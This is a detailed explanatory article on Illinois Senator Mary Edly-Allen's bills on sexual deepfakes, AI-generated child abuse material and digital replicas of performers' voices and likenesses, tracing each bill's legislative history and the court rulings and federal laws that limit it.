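# Mary Edly-Allen's Illinois bills on deepfakes, digital replicas and AI-generated sexual images

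## The senator, the Illinois legislature and the law before 2023

Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat in the Illinois Senate, has sponsored bills since 2023 to let people sue over AI-made images, voices and video of themselves. Her bills would also extend criminal law to some of that material and require labels on it. Those on fake sexual images, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and digital replicas of performers became law between 2023 and 2025. Her bills on general deepfakes, election advertising and labels for AI content had not passed when last checked. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with software so that it falsely appears to show a real person. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real person's voice or likeness, realistic enough to pass for that person.

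### Career and the Sauer case

Edly-Allen was a teacher before she entered politics. Her official biography, on the Illinois General Assembly's *Mary Edly-Allen (D)* page, lists two degrees in education and a job in adult education at Mundelein High School that included night classes for people learning English. In November 2018 she won the 51st district of the Illinois House, in Chicago's northern suburbs, by 374 votes. She took office in January 2019, lost the 2020 election to the Republican Chris Bos, and left the House in January 2021. In 2022 she won the 31st district of the Senate, succeeding Melinda Bush, and took office in January 2023. The General Assembly's page, which has entries up to May 2026, lists her as a sitting senator in the 104th General Assembly, which lasts until January 2027.

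The House seat Edly-Allen won in 2018 had belonged to Nick Sauer, a first-term Republican. He resigned on August 1 of that year amid accusations that he had posted nude photographs of a former girlfriend on a fake social media account, according to the Daily Herald's *Ex-congressman's wife appointed to seat of legislator who resigned amid sex scandal*. Peoria Public Radio's *Local GOP Picks Disgraced Illinois Lawmaker's Replacement* (2018) reported that local Republicans picked Helene Miller Walsh from about 20 contenders to replace him. Edly-Allen beat Miller Walsh in November.

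Sauer was then indicted over allegations that he had used the images to "catfish" other men by posing online as the woman in them. In May 2019 the Illinois House Democrats' *Edly-Allen Advances Legislation Adding Protections for Victims of Revenge Porn* (2019) presented her Senate Bill 1507 as a response to the calls for reform that came after the indictment. This was her party's account, but a leading Republican critic of the bill also told the House that recent events had made it necessary. The bill's wording, however, closely follows a model act that the Uniform Law Commission, a national body that drafts laws for states to adopt, approved in July 2018, before the accusations became public.

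Edly-Allen was the bill's chief sponsor in the House, the legislator responsible for guiding it through that chamber. The House took three roll calls on it on May 30, 2019, and she voted yes each time, according to the Illinois House of Representatives' *House Roll Call Senate Bill 1507* (2019) and *House Journal* (2019).

### How to read an Illinois bill record

Senate Bill 1507 went through nearly every stage that matters for Edly-Allen's later bills. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 1507*, Bush filed it in the Senate on February 15, 2019, and Edly-Allen became its chief House sponsor when it reached the House on April 12. Every bill needs a chief sponsor in each chamber, so a bill with a House number, such as House Bill 2123 of 2023 on fake sexual images, can still be one of Senator Edly-Allen's. Legislators also often file the same text in both chambers.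 Only one of the two bills has to pass, and the other can then get no further action without anyone having voted against the idea.

A new Senate bill goes first to Assignments, the committee that sends bills to other committees. The Rules Committee does the same job in the House. Before a hearing, anyone may file a witness slip, an online form that records support, opposition or no position and whether the person wants to testify. Slips show which companies and groups took a side, but they are a poor measure of public opinion because an organized group can file hundreds.

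The record counts yes, no and "present" votes separately. A bill needs a majority of all members elected to pass, which is 60 of 118 in the House and 30 of 59 in the Senate. A "present" vote therefore has the same effect as a no, but doesn't record the member as opposed.

The synopsis at the top of a bill's record can mislead because it describes the bill as introduced, and an amendment may have replaced that text. On May 22, 2019, Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 1507* (2019), which replaced everything after the enacting clause, the formal opening line of any bill. Members can offer such amendments in committee or on the floor, and the bill keeps its number and sponsors. Hers kept most of the bill's content but cut the time for suing over a shared image from four years to two. It also restored a $10,000 cap, which the Senate had removed, on statutory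 damages (a sum a court can award without proof of loss). Some bills begin as placeholders, with "TECH" in the short title, and have no content until they are amended.

The Senate had to vote again because the House had changed the bill. This step, called concurrence, took one day, and the Senate agreed to the changes 59 to 0 on May 31. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on August 23, and it became Public Act 101-0556. The "101" refers to the 101st General Assembly, which passed it.

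Most bills do not get that far. A Senate bill that misses a deadline goes back to Assignments, and its record then reads "Rule 3-9(a) / Re-referred to Assignments." This has been the status since April 2025 of Edly-Allen's bill on provenance data, the information attached to a file that records how it was made. Re-referral does not formally defeat a bill, because Assignments may send it out again until the two-year General Assembly ends. Bills that have not passed by then lapse. A 2020 Republican bill on removing private images from websites lapsed on January 13, 2021, which LegiScan's *IL SB3779* records as "Session Sine Die." A sponsor who wants to try again must file a new bill.

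### Four statutes and the gaps in them

When Edly-Allen entered the Senate, Illinois had four statutes that came close to covering deepfakes. Legislators had written them to address real recordings, real children or commercial advertising.

The oldest of the laws on private images was criminal. Early in 2014, Senator Hastings' *One step closer to outlawing revenge porn* noted that Illinois had no specific law on former partners who shared explicit pictures. The legislature created the offense at the end of that year. It is a Class 4 felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $25,000. A prosecutor must show that the defendant intentionally shared an image of an identifiable adult who was engaged in a sexual act or whose intimate parts were exposed. The prosecutor must also show that the defendant obtained the image in circumstances where a reasonable person would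 know it was to stay private, and knew or should have known that the person shown had not consented. Two of these requirements are hard to apply to a fake, because the intimate parts in it are not those of the person whose face it shows, and someone who makes an image has not obtained it in confidence from anyone.

The Illinois General Assembly's 2019 act, *Public Act 101-0556*, added a private right of action, which lets a victim sue without waiting for a prosecutor or an agency. She can recover the greater of her actual losses, including emotional distress, or statutory damages of up to $10,000 from each defendant. She can also recover whatever the defendant earned from the image, and punitive damages. The court may order the defendant to stop sharing the image and to pay her legal fees, and she may sue under a pseudonym. If she agreed to have a picture taken, that does not by itself count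 as consent to share it.

The 2019 act's definitions made it hard for deepfake victims to sue. The right to sue belonged to a "depicted individual," someone "whose body is shown, in whole or in part," in a private sexual image. An image was private if the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy when it was created or obtained, or if someone obtained it by theft, fraud, voyeurism or similar means. A deepfake that put a classmate's face from a public Instagram photo on a pornographic performer's body met neither test, because the body was the performer's and the photo was public. A victim whose real photograph had been "undressed" by software could argue that part of her own body was still shown, but she would still have had to persuade a court that the result was private. The legislature closed this gap in 2023 by adding the face to the definition and digitally altered images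 to the act. Until then, a victim could try older claims such as defamation, which the 2019 act left intact.

The child pornography statute, whose subject Illinois law now calls child sexual abuse material, looked broader. It covered depictions by computer, and one clause extended it to any image that appeared to show a minor, however it was made. That clause would have covered AI-generated material, but the Illinois Supreme Court held it unconstitutional in *People v. Alexander* (2003), following the 2002 federal decision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The rest of the statute clearly covered images of real children, but it was less certain whether it covered an image with a real child's face and a generated body.

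Cloned voices came under the Right of Publicity Act, in force since 1999. It bars the use of a person's identity, including name, image, likeness and voice, for commercial purposes without written consent. Commercial purposes means selling or advertising goods or services, or raising funds. A company that used an imitation of a singer's voice in an advertisement therefore risked liability, though it could argue that a synthetic voice was not hers. The maker of a fake song faced less risk, because the act exempts portrayals and impersonations in musical works, films, broadcasts and other audio or visual works that are not themselves advertisements. It also exempts news and political campaigns. A performer whose cloned voice appeared on a new recording that did not promote a product had a weak case.

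### Ashcroft, Austin and Section 230

Two court decisions and a federal statute restrict what a state may do about these gaps.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a 1996 federal law that banned sexual images that appeared to show minors, even where no real child was involved. The government may ban child pornography without showing that it is obscene, because making it involves abusing a child. The Court reasoned that computer-generated images of invented children involve no such crime, and that the government's fear that they would encourage abuse or make prosecutions harder did not justify banning lawful speech. States can still punish obscene material, whether or not a real child appears in it, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. The Court did not rule on the ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, which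 it said affect the interests of real children. A law on AI-generated abuse material is therefore most open to challenge when it requires neither a recognizable child nor obscenity.

The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the 2014 felony statute by five votes to two in *People v. Austin* (2019). The defendant shared an account with her fiancé and found through it nude pictures that a neighbor had sent him. After the engagement ended, she sent some of them to his family with a letter giving her side of the story. A trial judge dismissed the charge, ruling that the statute violated free speech, and the Supreme Court reversed. It declined to treat private sexual images as a category of unprotected speech. But it held that the law regulated an invasion of privacy rather than a message, and so had only to serve a substantial public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The two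 dissenters thought that a law singling out sexual images plainly regulates content and should face the strictest test.

Austin gives deepfake bills only limited support, because the majority relied on privacy and a fake discloses nothing private about the person in it. Defenders of a deepfake law can point to deception or to harm to reputation and dignity, but the court did not decide whether those interests would be enough.

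Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. It bars courts from treating an "interactive computer service" as the publisher of information somebody else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the protection applies even after a company receives notice of a harmful post. A platform loses this protection for material it helped create.

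Edly-Allen encountered this law in the House debate on the 2019 act (Illinois House of Representatives, *Transcription Debate*, 2019). Under one clause, the act imposed no liability on such services for other people's content. Deanne Mazzochi, a Republican, said that her party supported the idea of the bill but that this clause would protect the revenge porn sites the bill was meant to stop. She asked Edly-Allen to withdraw the bill and fix it. Edly-Allen refused, saying that Mazzochi was confusing services with content providers. Another Democrat, Daniel Didech, argued that the clause limited only the new act and did not affect any liability under other laws.

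Mazzochi read the federal definition more accurately, since it is broad enough to cover a small site that hosts uploads from angry former partners. But removing the clause would have done little for victims, because Section 230 would have blocked most such suits anyway. The House passed the bill 94 to 0, with 18 members, all but one of them Republican, voting "present." Later that day Tom Demmer, a Republican leader who had voted yes, had the House reconsider. He said that the members with concerns would work on separate legislation and urged his side to support the bill. It passed again, 115 to 0 with one "present." Mazzochi had left for the day before the second vote. In March 2021 a bill to revise six sections of the act failed in a House committee by six votes to nine, with Mazzochi voting for it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2021).

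Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, and federal courts disagree about what the exception covers. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, limits it to federal intellectual property law. The Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it also covers a state right of publicity, so a person may be able to sue a platform over an unauthorized use of her likeness. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, where neither ruling is binding.

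## Laws on fake sexual images and AI-generated child abuse material, 2023 to 2025

Edly-Allen's first deepfake bill in the Senate, the Digital Forgeries Act (Senate Bill 1392), covered far more than sexual images. She filed it on February 6, 2023, three days after Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, a Democratic representative and lawyer from Glenview, filed the same proposal in the House as House Bill 2123. The House bill became law after Edly-Allen rewrote it to cover only sexual images.

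### The Digital Forgeries Act

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2123* (2023) defined a digital forgery as any audio or visual material made or altered to look like a realistic record of something a person did or said. The person depicted could sue anyone who distributed it without her consent, made it with the intent to distribute it, or asked someone else to make it for that purpose. She had to show that the defendant meant to harass, threaten or harm her, or was reckless about whether harm would follow. An intent to incite violence or to interfere with an official proceeding, including an election, was also enough. A cloned voice of a school principal making racist remarks or a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could have qualified. A clear label protected the distributor unless the material was sexual.

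Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, helped shape the wording. According to Hensel (2023), in *Illinois lawmakers are looking to block deep fake forgeries*, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 8 that deepfakes had become better and much easier to make over the previous five years, and that the bill was constitutional. Jil Tracy, a Republican senator from Quincy, asked whether candidates would be able to sue over political ads. Kugler answered that a satire so persuasive that viewers do not recognize it as satire "really missed the mark." His answer covered satire but not ordinary attack ads, which are meant to damage a candidate's reputation. The makers of an attack ad containing a realistic fake would have needed to label it to be safe from a suit.

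The committee approved Senate Bill 1392 by 9 votes to 0, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bill went back to the Assignments Committee on March 31 and lapsed in January 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 1392* (2023). By then the Senate had little need of it, because the House had passed House Bill 2123 by 109 to 0 on March 23 and Edly-Allen had become that bill's chief Senate sponsor.

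On April 20 she filed Senate Committee Amendment 1, which replaced the whole text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2123* (2023) shows that the amendment dropped the new act and instead extended the 2019 civil act to fake sexual images. The rules on voices, on nonsexual fakes and on people who make or commission a forgery all disappeared. (Edly-Allen returned to the broad version in 2024 with Senate Bill 2786.)

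The Senate passed the narrower bill 56 to 0 on May 11, and the House then had to agree to the change. Its Judiciary – Civil Committee had backed the original bill 14 to 0 but recommended the new version 10 to 4. The four members' reasons do not appear in the bill's record or in news coverage. The amendment made defendants liable for recklessness under the 2019 act and removed that act's exemption for online services. The committee had not considered either change before, and either could explain the no votes. The full House agreed the next day, 113 to 0. Pritzker signed the bill on July 28, and it took effect as Public Act 103-0294 on January 1, 2024.

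The act Pritzker signed gives no claim to a person defamed by a nonsexual deepfake, or to a woman who discovers that an acquaintance has made a fake nude of her but has neither shared it nor threatened to. When the Illinois Senate Democrats announced the signing, they described the original bill instead, including a right to sue anyone who "distributes, creates or solicits" a harmful digital forgery.

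### What a victim has to prove

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2123 Enrolled* defines a sexual image as one that "shows or falsely appears to show" a person's intimate parts or the person in a sexual act. The victim can sue if a reasonable person could identify her and she suffered harm, which can be emotional distress alone. The defendant must have deliberately shared the image without her consent, even with just one other person, or threatened to share it.

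The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant knew, or recklessly disregarded the possibility, that she had not consented, that the image was private or digitally altered, and that she was identifiable. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, because someone who forwards a picture can plausibly deny knowing where it came from but will find it harder to deny ignoring obvious signs.

The defendant must be over 18, so a 16-year-old student who circulates a fake nude of a classmate is not liable under this act.

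A defendant cannot escape liability by disclosing that the image is fake. People who know a nude is fake can still use it to humiliate the person in it, and the humiliation is much of the harm. But if every viewer had seen a label disclosing that the image was fake, the state could not defend the act in court by citing an interest in preventing deception. It would have to rely on harm to dignity and reputation, which the Illinois Supreme Court did not address in *Austin*.

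The damages are the same as in the 2019 act. In setting statutory damages, still capped at $10,000, the court considers the ages of the people involved, how many times the defendant shared the image and how widely. The 2023 amendment also named temporary restraining orders, preliminary injunctions and permanent injunctions. The act lets a court grant these orders to a "prevailing plaintiff," which is awkward drafting because the first two normally come before anyone has won the case.

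### Objections and the December 2023 law

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois opposed the bill even after the Senate narrowed it. Its spokesman Ed Yohnka called it "markedly improved," according to NPR Illinois' *Victims of ‘deepfake porn’ and ‘doxing’ could have right to sue*, but he objected to letting courts issue restraining orders before deciding a case. Courts are wary of orders that stop speech before it is shown to be unlawful. Damages, however, usually come too late to stop images from spreading. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Vickie Smith, who led the Illinois Coalition Against Domestic Violence, praised the restraining orders because they could prevent that spread.

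Angela Inzano, also of the ACLU, said in WTTW News' *Illinois Bills Look to Crack Down on Deepfakes and Doxing* that the bill "lowers existing legal thresholds," probably referring to the recklessness standard. WTTW News also reported that the right to sue in this bill, and in another on publishing people's private information, had alarmed motion picture and cable organizations. The original House Bill 2123 posed more risk to filmmakers than the final version, because a realistic digital re-creation of a real person in a drama could have counted as a digital forgery. The amendment mostly confined that risk to nudity and sex scenes.

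Edly-Allen came back to the subject in the fall with Senate Bill 382, which Senate President Don Harmon had filed in February as a placeholder. She took it over on October 24. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0382* (2023), the Senate passed it 57 to 0 the next day and the House passed it 114 to 0 on November 8. Pritzker signed it on December 8, and it took effect immediately as Public Act 103-0571.

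Senate Bill 382 corrected a basic mistake in House Bill 2123, which had kept the 2019 definition of a depicted individual, a definition that excluded most deepfake victims. The new law changed "body" to "face or body" and added digitally altered sexual images to the definition. It took effect more than three weeks before House Bill 2123, so no victim had to sue under the faulty wording.

It also defined a digitally altered sexual image as one that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, so the act does not cover an obvious cartoon or a crude collage of a politician.

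Senate Bill 382 also extended the exceptions in House Bill 2123 to fake images. House Bill 2123 had excused good-faith sharing by police, in court, for medical purposes or to report misconduct, as well as sharing related to a matter of public concern, but only for private images. A friend who sent a fake to the police as evidence therefore could not clearly rely on any exception. The defendant has to prove that an exception applies. Under a rule in House Bill 2123, an image is not a matter of public concern merely because it shows a public figure or comes with a political message.

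These changes answered part of the criticism by giving journalists and satirists some protection. They did not address recklessness or early restraining orders. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0571* amended only the original act's definitions and exceptions and did not change its sections on liability and remedies.

House Bill 2123 deleted the exemption for online services from the section on liability, and Senate Bill 382 did not restore it there. Deanne Mazzochi had attacked the exemption in 2019. Its removal makes little difference to most platforms because Section 230 still protects them.

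### House Bill 4623 and child sexual abuse material

The civil act carries no criminal penalty. In 2024 Kwame Raoul, the state's attorney general, proposed a criminal bill, House Bill 4623, which Gong-Gershowitz sponsored in the House and Edly-Allen in the Senate. The bill treated images of real children differently from images of invented ones.

The bill extended the existing law on child sexual abuse material to cover more images of real children. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4623* (2024), the statute now covers an image that contains part of an actual child under 18 and makes the child appear to engage in sexual activity. This includes a real child's face on a generated body, which had been in doubt. The House exempted images that show only their creator, such as a teenager's picture of herself.

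The bill created a crime called obscene depiction of a purported child, which covers images of invented children. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 5/11-20.4* follows the Supreme Court's test for obscenity. A work meets that test if the average person would find that, as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The crime can be a Class X felony, the most serious class in Illinois short of first-degree murder, if the invented child is indistinguishable from a real child under 13. A repeat offense at that level carries at least nine years in prison. The section's current text exempts online services from liability for what other people post, a protection that the civil act no longer spells out.

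The House narrowed this crime before passing the bill. It removed cartoons and animation from the definition, replaced "possess" with "obtain," and deleted the clause that made it a crime to produce or generate an obscene depiction. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul's Legislation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) nevertheless states that the law prohibits using AI to "create" such obscene imagery. This overstates the law on images of invented children, because generating an image was no longer an offense in itself under the new section.

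The bill's other new crime was the nonconsensual sharing of sexually explicit digitized depictions. The Illinois House Democrats said it covers more than cases involving minors, so prosecutors can use it when the victim is an adult. This filled a gap in the 2014 felony statute, which legislators had written for real, private pictures.

Experts from Raoul's office testified in committee about how realistic the technology had become. They said that such material harms the reputation, emotional health and privacy of the children whose images are used in it, and that even fully artificial images perpetuate abusive behavior, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Applauds Passage of Bill Regarding Child Pornography* (2024). Raoul added that predators use the images to groom children. His office also said that reports to its task force on child exploitation had risen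 46 percent in 2023, but that figure includes reports about real photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI.

Gong-Gershowitz conceded that AI-generated content may not harm a real child. She said the harm is that "it normalizes abusive behavior," the television station WAND reported. The House passed the bill 113 to 0 on April 18, and the Senate passed it 58 to 0 on May 26. Pritzker signed it on August 9, 2024, and it took effect as Public Act 103-0825 on January 1, 2025.

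### United States v. Anderegg

The part of the 2024 law on real children is fairly likely to survive a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court in *Ashcroft* distinguished altered pictures of identifiable children from wholly invented ones. The part on invented children relies on the material being obscene. In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois limited how far a government can go on that basis.

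Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, under a 2003 law that bans obscene depictions of minors even if the minor does not exist. They allege he used Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, to make hundreds of sexual images of young children, and that he sent such images to a minor on Instagram. They concede that the images behind the charges show no real child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. Judge Lee (2026) upheld the dismissal for the Seventh Circuit in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*.

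The argument depends on where the images were, because the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state may not punish a person for merely possessing obscene material at home. It made an exception in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) for material showing real children, because demand for it leads to their abuse. Because Anderegg's images showed no real child, the appeals court held that *Stanley* applied unless the government had some other compelling reason. The full opinion, in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), discusses four such reasons: abusers may use the images to groom children, the images may normalize abuse, banning them may shrink the market for real material, and investigators may be unable to tell real from fake. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in *Ashcroft*, and the appeals judges held that they had to follow that decision despite their misgivings.

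Raoul and Gong-Gershowitz gave two of those reasons, grooming and normalization, for House Bill 4623. The Illinois crime could still stand without them, because a state needs no such justification to punish people who distribute obscene material, and the Supreme Court has recognized no right to receive or import it. The change from "possess" to "obtain" therefore makes the statute easier to defend. The statute is hardest to defend when applied to someone who generates an obscene image on his own computer and keeps it at home. A prosecutor would first have to argue that he had "obtained" the image, and the defendant could then cite *Stanley*. Illinois state courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit on this question, though they would take its reasoning seriously.

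The ruling concerned only the possession charge and left the other three in place. In a separate opinion, Lee and one colleague asked the Supreme Court for more guidance. Calvert made the same request in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (November 2026).

### House Bill 3671 and the place of trial

Edly-Allen had only a small part in the next law on sexual images, House Bill 3671 of 2025. Under it, a person accused of sharing private sexual images can be tried in either the county where the crime occurred or the county where the victim lives. The DuPage County State's Attorney's Office initiated the bill, according to Rep. Dan Ugaste's *Rep. Ugaste Supports Passage of HB 3671*, which gives the example of a sender in another state. Suzy Glowiak Hilton was the chief sponsor in the Senate. Edly-Allen joined as a co-sponsor on May 22, the day the Senate passed it 58 to 0, according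 to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3671* (2025). The House had passed it 106 to 0, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law probably does not cover deepfakes, because it names only the 2014 crime of sharing private sexual images, and House Bill 4623 put the sharing of sexual deepfakes in a separate section. Another 2025 proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3028* (2025), would have added computer-generated images to the 2014 crime, which suggests its sponsor did not think the crime already covered them.

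### A fake nude in a group chat

Suppose a man uses an app to turn a colleague's staff photo into a realistic nude, writes "AI" across it and sends it to coworkers. She can sue him under the civil act if she suffers distress and he knew, or ignored the likelihood, that she had not agreed. Senate Bill 382's definition requires the picture to appear authentic, and he may argue that the label prevents this. A court would more likely judge how real the image looks without the label, because his reading would defeat the rule that a label is no defense.

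She can also sue a coworker who forwards the picture, if he was at least reckless, but not one who only looks at it. Section 230 would probably block a suit against the messaging service. If the sender were 17, she would have to rely on other claims, such as defamation. The label would weaken a defamation claim because viewers can see from it that the picture is not real.

A state prosecutor could consider charging the 2024 crime of sharing sexually explicit digitized depictions. If the colleague in the picture were under 18, the law on child sexual abuse material could apply instead.

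Federal prosecutors could also use the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent, including AI-made fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real pictures. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult. The sender's label would help him more under this law, because the federal definition applies to the picture as a whole. He could also argue that sending a message to eight people is not publication.

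The federal act gives the woman no right to sue, so she would still need the Illinois act to recover damages. But since May 2026, the federal act has required public platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which Illinois law cannot easily do because of Section 230. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that fail to comply. The removal rule would help her if one of the coworkers posted the picture on a public site.

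## Laws on digital copies of a person's voice and likeness, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Edly-Allen filed a bill to let recording artists and their labels sue over AI imitations of the artists' voices. The Illinois Senate Democrats illustrated the need for it with "Heart on My Sleeve," a 2023 song that seemed to be by Drake and The Weeknd but was made by a TikTok user with AI. TikTok, Spotify and other platforms removed it within days after claims by the artists' label, Universal Music Group, but by then the video had more than nine million views.

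The bill's number is SB 3325, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 3325* (2024), though the announcement also calls it SB 3225. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 7 votes to 0 on March 13, but the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on April 19. The House version, Gong-Gershowitz's House Bill 4875, reached the Senate the same day, with Edly-Allen as its chief sponsor there.

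### From Senate Bill 3325 to House Bill 4875

The maker of a fake song such as "Heart on My Sleeve" faced little risk under the Right of Publicity Act of 1999, which covered only commercial uses such as advertising and exempted musical works. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3325* (2024) would have widened the definition of a commercial purpose to include releasing a recording with a simulated version of a person's identity as a substitute for the person's own work. But the bill as introduced kept the exemption for musical works, so the song's maker might still have escaped liability.

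The bill as introduced was harsher on technology companies than the final law. Anyone who helped someone violate the act could be liable if they had "reason to know" of the violation. Helping included distributing software whose main purpose was to reproduce particular people's identities, such as an app for cloning famous singers.

House Bill 4875 started with the same text and met more resistance than Edly-Allen's earlier deepfake bills. It passed the House on April 18 by 79 to 24. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Roll Call* (2024) shows that all the no votes came from Republicans, though their leader, Tony McCombie, voted yes. In the Senate, Edly-Allen filed three amendments in two weeks. The first never reached the Judiciary Committee. The committee adopted the second, which added most of the exceptions in the final law, but the committee's three Republicans still voted against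 the bill on May 8. A week later, all nine committee members backed her third amendment, which revised several definitions.

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 0 on May 17, 2024, and the House accepted the changes 112 to 0 on May 24, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4875* (2024). Of the 24 representatives who had opposed it in April, 23 voted yes and one did not vote. Pritzker signed it on August 9, and it took effect as Public Act 103-0836 on January 1, 2025. Illinois was the second state with such a law, according to IPWatchdog's *Illinois Becomes Second State to Ban Unauthorized Digital Replicas* (2024). Tennessee had passed the first, the ELVIS Act, in March 2024.

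### What the 2024 act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* defines a digital replica as a "newly created, electronic representation" of a real person's voice, image or likeness. The replica must be made with a computer or other technology and fixed in a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person did not actually perform or appear. The definition therefore probably excludes a fake still photograph and a voice changed live on an unrecorded call. It also does not cover style, so an AI song that imitates Drake's writing style but not his voice is lawful under this act.

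The replica must also be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that it is the voice, image or likeness of the particular individual "being imitated." This could mean that listeners must think they are hearing the real Drake, so a prominent "AI" label might protect the uploader. It could also mean only that listeners must recognize whose voice the software imitates, and then a label would make no difference.

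The act's main rule bars anyone from knowingly distributing a recording or audiovisual work to the public with actual knowledge that it contains an unauthorized digital replica. The rule applies even if the distributor has no commercial purpose, and the old exemption for musical works and films does not apply to it. Because of those two changes, the law covers a fake song released for free. Making a replica and keeping it private is not a violation.

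Anyone whose voice or likeness appears in a replica can sue, not just performers. A record label can also sue if it has an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings. The act does not require the label to get the artist's agreement first. The label's right to sue helps an artist who can't afford a lawsuit, but it also lets the label sue over a fan's track that the artist likes.

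A House amendment in March removed the word "exercise" from the labels' right to "exercise and enforce" an artist's rights, which suggests that a label may sue over a clone but may not license one itself. But another clause treats a replica as unauthorized if it lacks the consent of the "appropriate person or persons" in the enforcement section, which now includes labels. A label could therefore argue that its own consent is enough to release an AI album in its singer's voice.

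The act is also unclear about how long it protects people after death. An older rule bars commercial use of a person's identity for 50 years after death, and House Bill 4875 extended it to replicas. But the new ban on distribution has no time limit, and the act defines an "individual" as a living or deceased person. An heir could try to use the ban against a noncommercial replica of someone who died long ago.

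House Bill 4875 kept the damages in the 1999 act. A successful plaintiff can recover her losses and the defendant's profits from the replica, or $1,000 if that is more, and a court can add punitive damages if the violation was willful. The $1,000 gives a little-known singer little reason to sue. The court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, which could make a suit worthwhile, but she risks having to pay the defendant's fees if she loses.

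A person who helps someone else distribute a replica can be liable only after learning that the other person is infringing. Internet and phone companies are liable only for replicas they create, and data centers are not liable at all. Companies that only store or provide access to users' material also have a defense if they act quickly to remove a replica once they know about it. This procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the federal law under which copyright owners send platforms notices to take material down. The Illinois act also states that it does not override Section 230.

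If the act had been in force in 2023, Universal could have sued the TikTok user who uploaded "Heart on My Sleeve," since he knew that neither singer had agreed to it. A fan who reposted the song knowing it was an unauthorized imitation could also have been liable. TikTok and Spotify would probably not have been liable because they removed the song. No court is known to have interpreted the 2024 provisions.

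### What the music, film and technology groups got

The Recording Academy, which presents the Grammy Awards, was the bill's most active supporter. Its advocacy chief, Todd Dupler, said in Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz's *Gong-Gershowitz Led Measure to Protect Creative Workers* (2024) that the Academy had helped "craft the original legislation." Two board members from its Chicago chapter, Jeff Becker and Dani Deahl, testified for the bill. Deahl told legislators she had heard an AI copy of her voice "delivering messages I never endorsed," according to the Academy. The Academy got the labels' right to sue and a ban that covers much more than advertising, but not liability for companies that distribute voice-cloning tools.

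Technology companies objected most to that liability. CCIA (2024), a trade group for communications and technology firms, wrote to senators in March that developers cannot predict every use of their products. It warned that some AI firms might leave Illinois and asked the legislature to hold the user responsible instead. Edly-Allen's first Senate amendment kept the clause on tools but required actual knowledge that the person had not authorized the use (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to House Bill 4875*, 2024). The final act omits the clause. A toolmaker could still be liable for helping a particular user it knows to be infringing, but not simply for offering an app that clones singers.

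CCIA also asked for a list of exceptions. The final act contains most of them, including those for news, documentaries, criticism and parody, but not the one for minor or incidental uses. CCIA had worried that the original bill might affect tribute bands, karaoke recordings and school talent shows. The definition of a digital replica largely removes that worry, because a human impersonator's performance is not a computer-made copy of the star's voice.

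Despite the changes, some critics still opposed the bill at the time of the Senate hearing. Witness slips in FastDemocracy's *PUBLICITY ACT-USE OF AI* (2024) show that CCIA, the technology group TechNet and the Digital Media Association, which represents music streaming services, opposed it on May 7. The Motion Picture Association, the trade group for the major film studios, had opposed it in the House in March but filed no slip in the Senate. After the bill passed the Senate, Edly-Allen thanked the Motion Picture Association, TechNet and the Software Alliance, which represents business software companies, for working on it, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Her thanks show that they took part in negotiations but don't establish that they endorsed the result.

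### Parody and commentary

Critics of laws like this mainly argue that they can discourage lawful speech about real people. CCIA argued that the Illinois bill would burden existing creative uses and that liability should apply only to people who intend to deceive or who break some other law. The ACLU of Illinois also registered opposition in the House.

The exceptions address much of this criticism. The ban does not apply to replicas in news, public affairs, sports broadcasts or political campaigns, or to those used for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody. These exceptions apply even if the replica fools people, so a comedian who clones a governor's voice for a sketch does not have to prove that every listener knew it was fake. They also leave a large gap, because a campaign can use a convincing fake of its opponent without violating this act.

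Other exceptions depend on whether the replica misleads people. A work with political, educational or newsworthy value loses its protection if the maker intends people to mistake the replica for an authentic recording and they do. A docudrama or biographical film loses its protection if viewers would reasonably think the replica is a real recording or that the person took part, whatever the filmmaker intended. A studio that re-creates a dead actor's voice for a film about his life can reduce this risk by telling the audience that the voice is a replica.

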